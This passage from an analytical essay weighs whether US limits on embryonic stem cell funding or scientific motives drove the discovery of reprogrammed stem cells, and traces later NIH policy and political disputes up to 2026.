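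The American funding rule is a much less likely cause. Yamanaka worked in Japan with Japanese money and had begun the project around 2000, before the rule existed. Bush did favour alternatives, and in *The President's Radio Address* (Bush, 2001) he said the government would spend $250 million that year on stem cells from adults, animals, umbilical cords and placentas. In June 2007 he ordered the health department to support ways of obtaining versatile cells without harming embryos, but this was ten months after the mouse result and only five months before the human one.

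Researchers also had strong scientific reasons to try reprogramming. The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, had shown that an egg could reset the nucleus of an adult cell, and biologists wanted to know how. Doctors wanted cells that matched the patient, because the immune system is less likely to attack them. Thomson pursued reprogramming even though he could already use embryonic lines with federal money. Reprogramming also depended on the research that people objected to. Takahashi and Yamanaka chose most of their 24 candidate genes because of their role in mouse embryonic stem cells, and scientists judged the new human cells by comparing them with human embryonic ones.

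As with Genentech's synthetic genes, an ethical worry and a technical advantage favored the same choice, and nobody can know what would have happened without the controversy. The discovery would probably have come anyway, though perhaps later or from another laboratory. Furman's method can't settle the question because it follows research that builds on the core embryonic papers and misses scientists who left for a new field. In the same data, however, the US share of adult and animal stem cell research began to fall in 2003, which hints that the rule did not push many Americans into that work.

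Later spending favours the scientific explanation. NIH (2026) reports that its support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for reprogrammed cells has kept growing. Obama had lifted the limits years earlier and scientists could choose from 503 approved embryonic lines, so they had no funding rule to escape. But the NIH also notes that embryonic cells require more resources and oversight. The extra oversight exists because of the ethical dispute, so reprogrammed cells are more convenient partly because of the objection.

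The alternative to embryonic cells has since strengthened the objectors' case. In 2001 they had to ask patients to give up a possible cure, but now they can argue that scientists have another way to find one. On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped approving new embryonic stem cell lines while it reviewed whether newer techniques could replace them, though scientists could still use the approved ones. The ISSCR, the main international society of stem cell researchers, replied that embryonic cells remain essential. In April, 23 Republican members of Congress asked the NIH to end embryonic stem cell research and use the newer methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026). Roger Wicker, a sponsor of the 1995 ban, was one of the two lawmakers who led the request.
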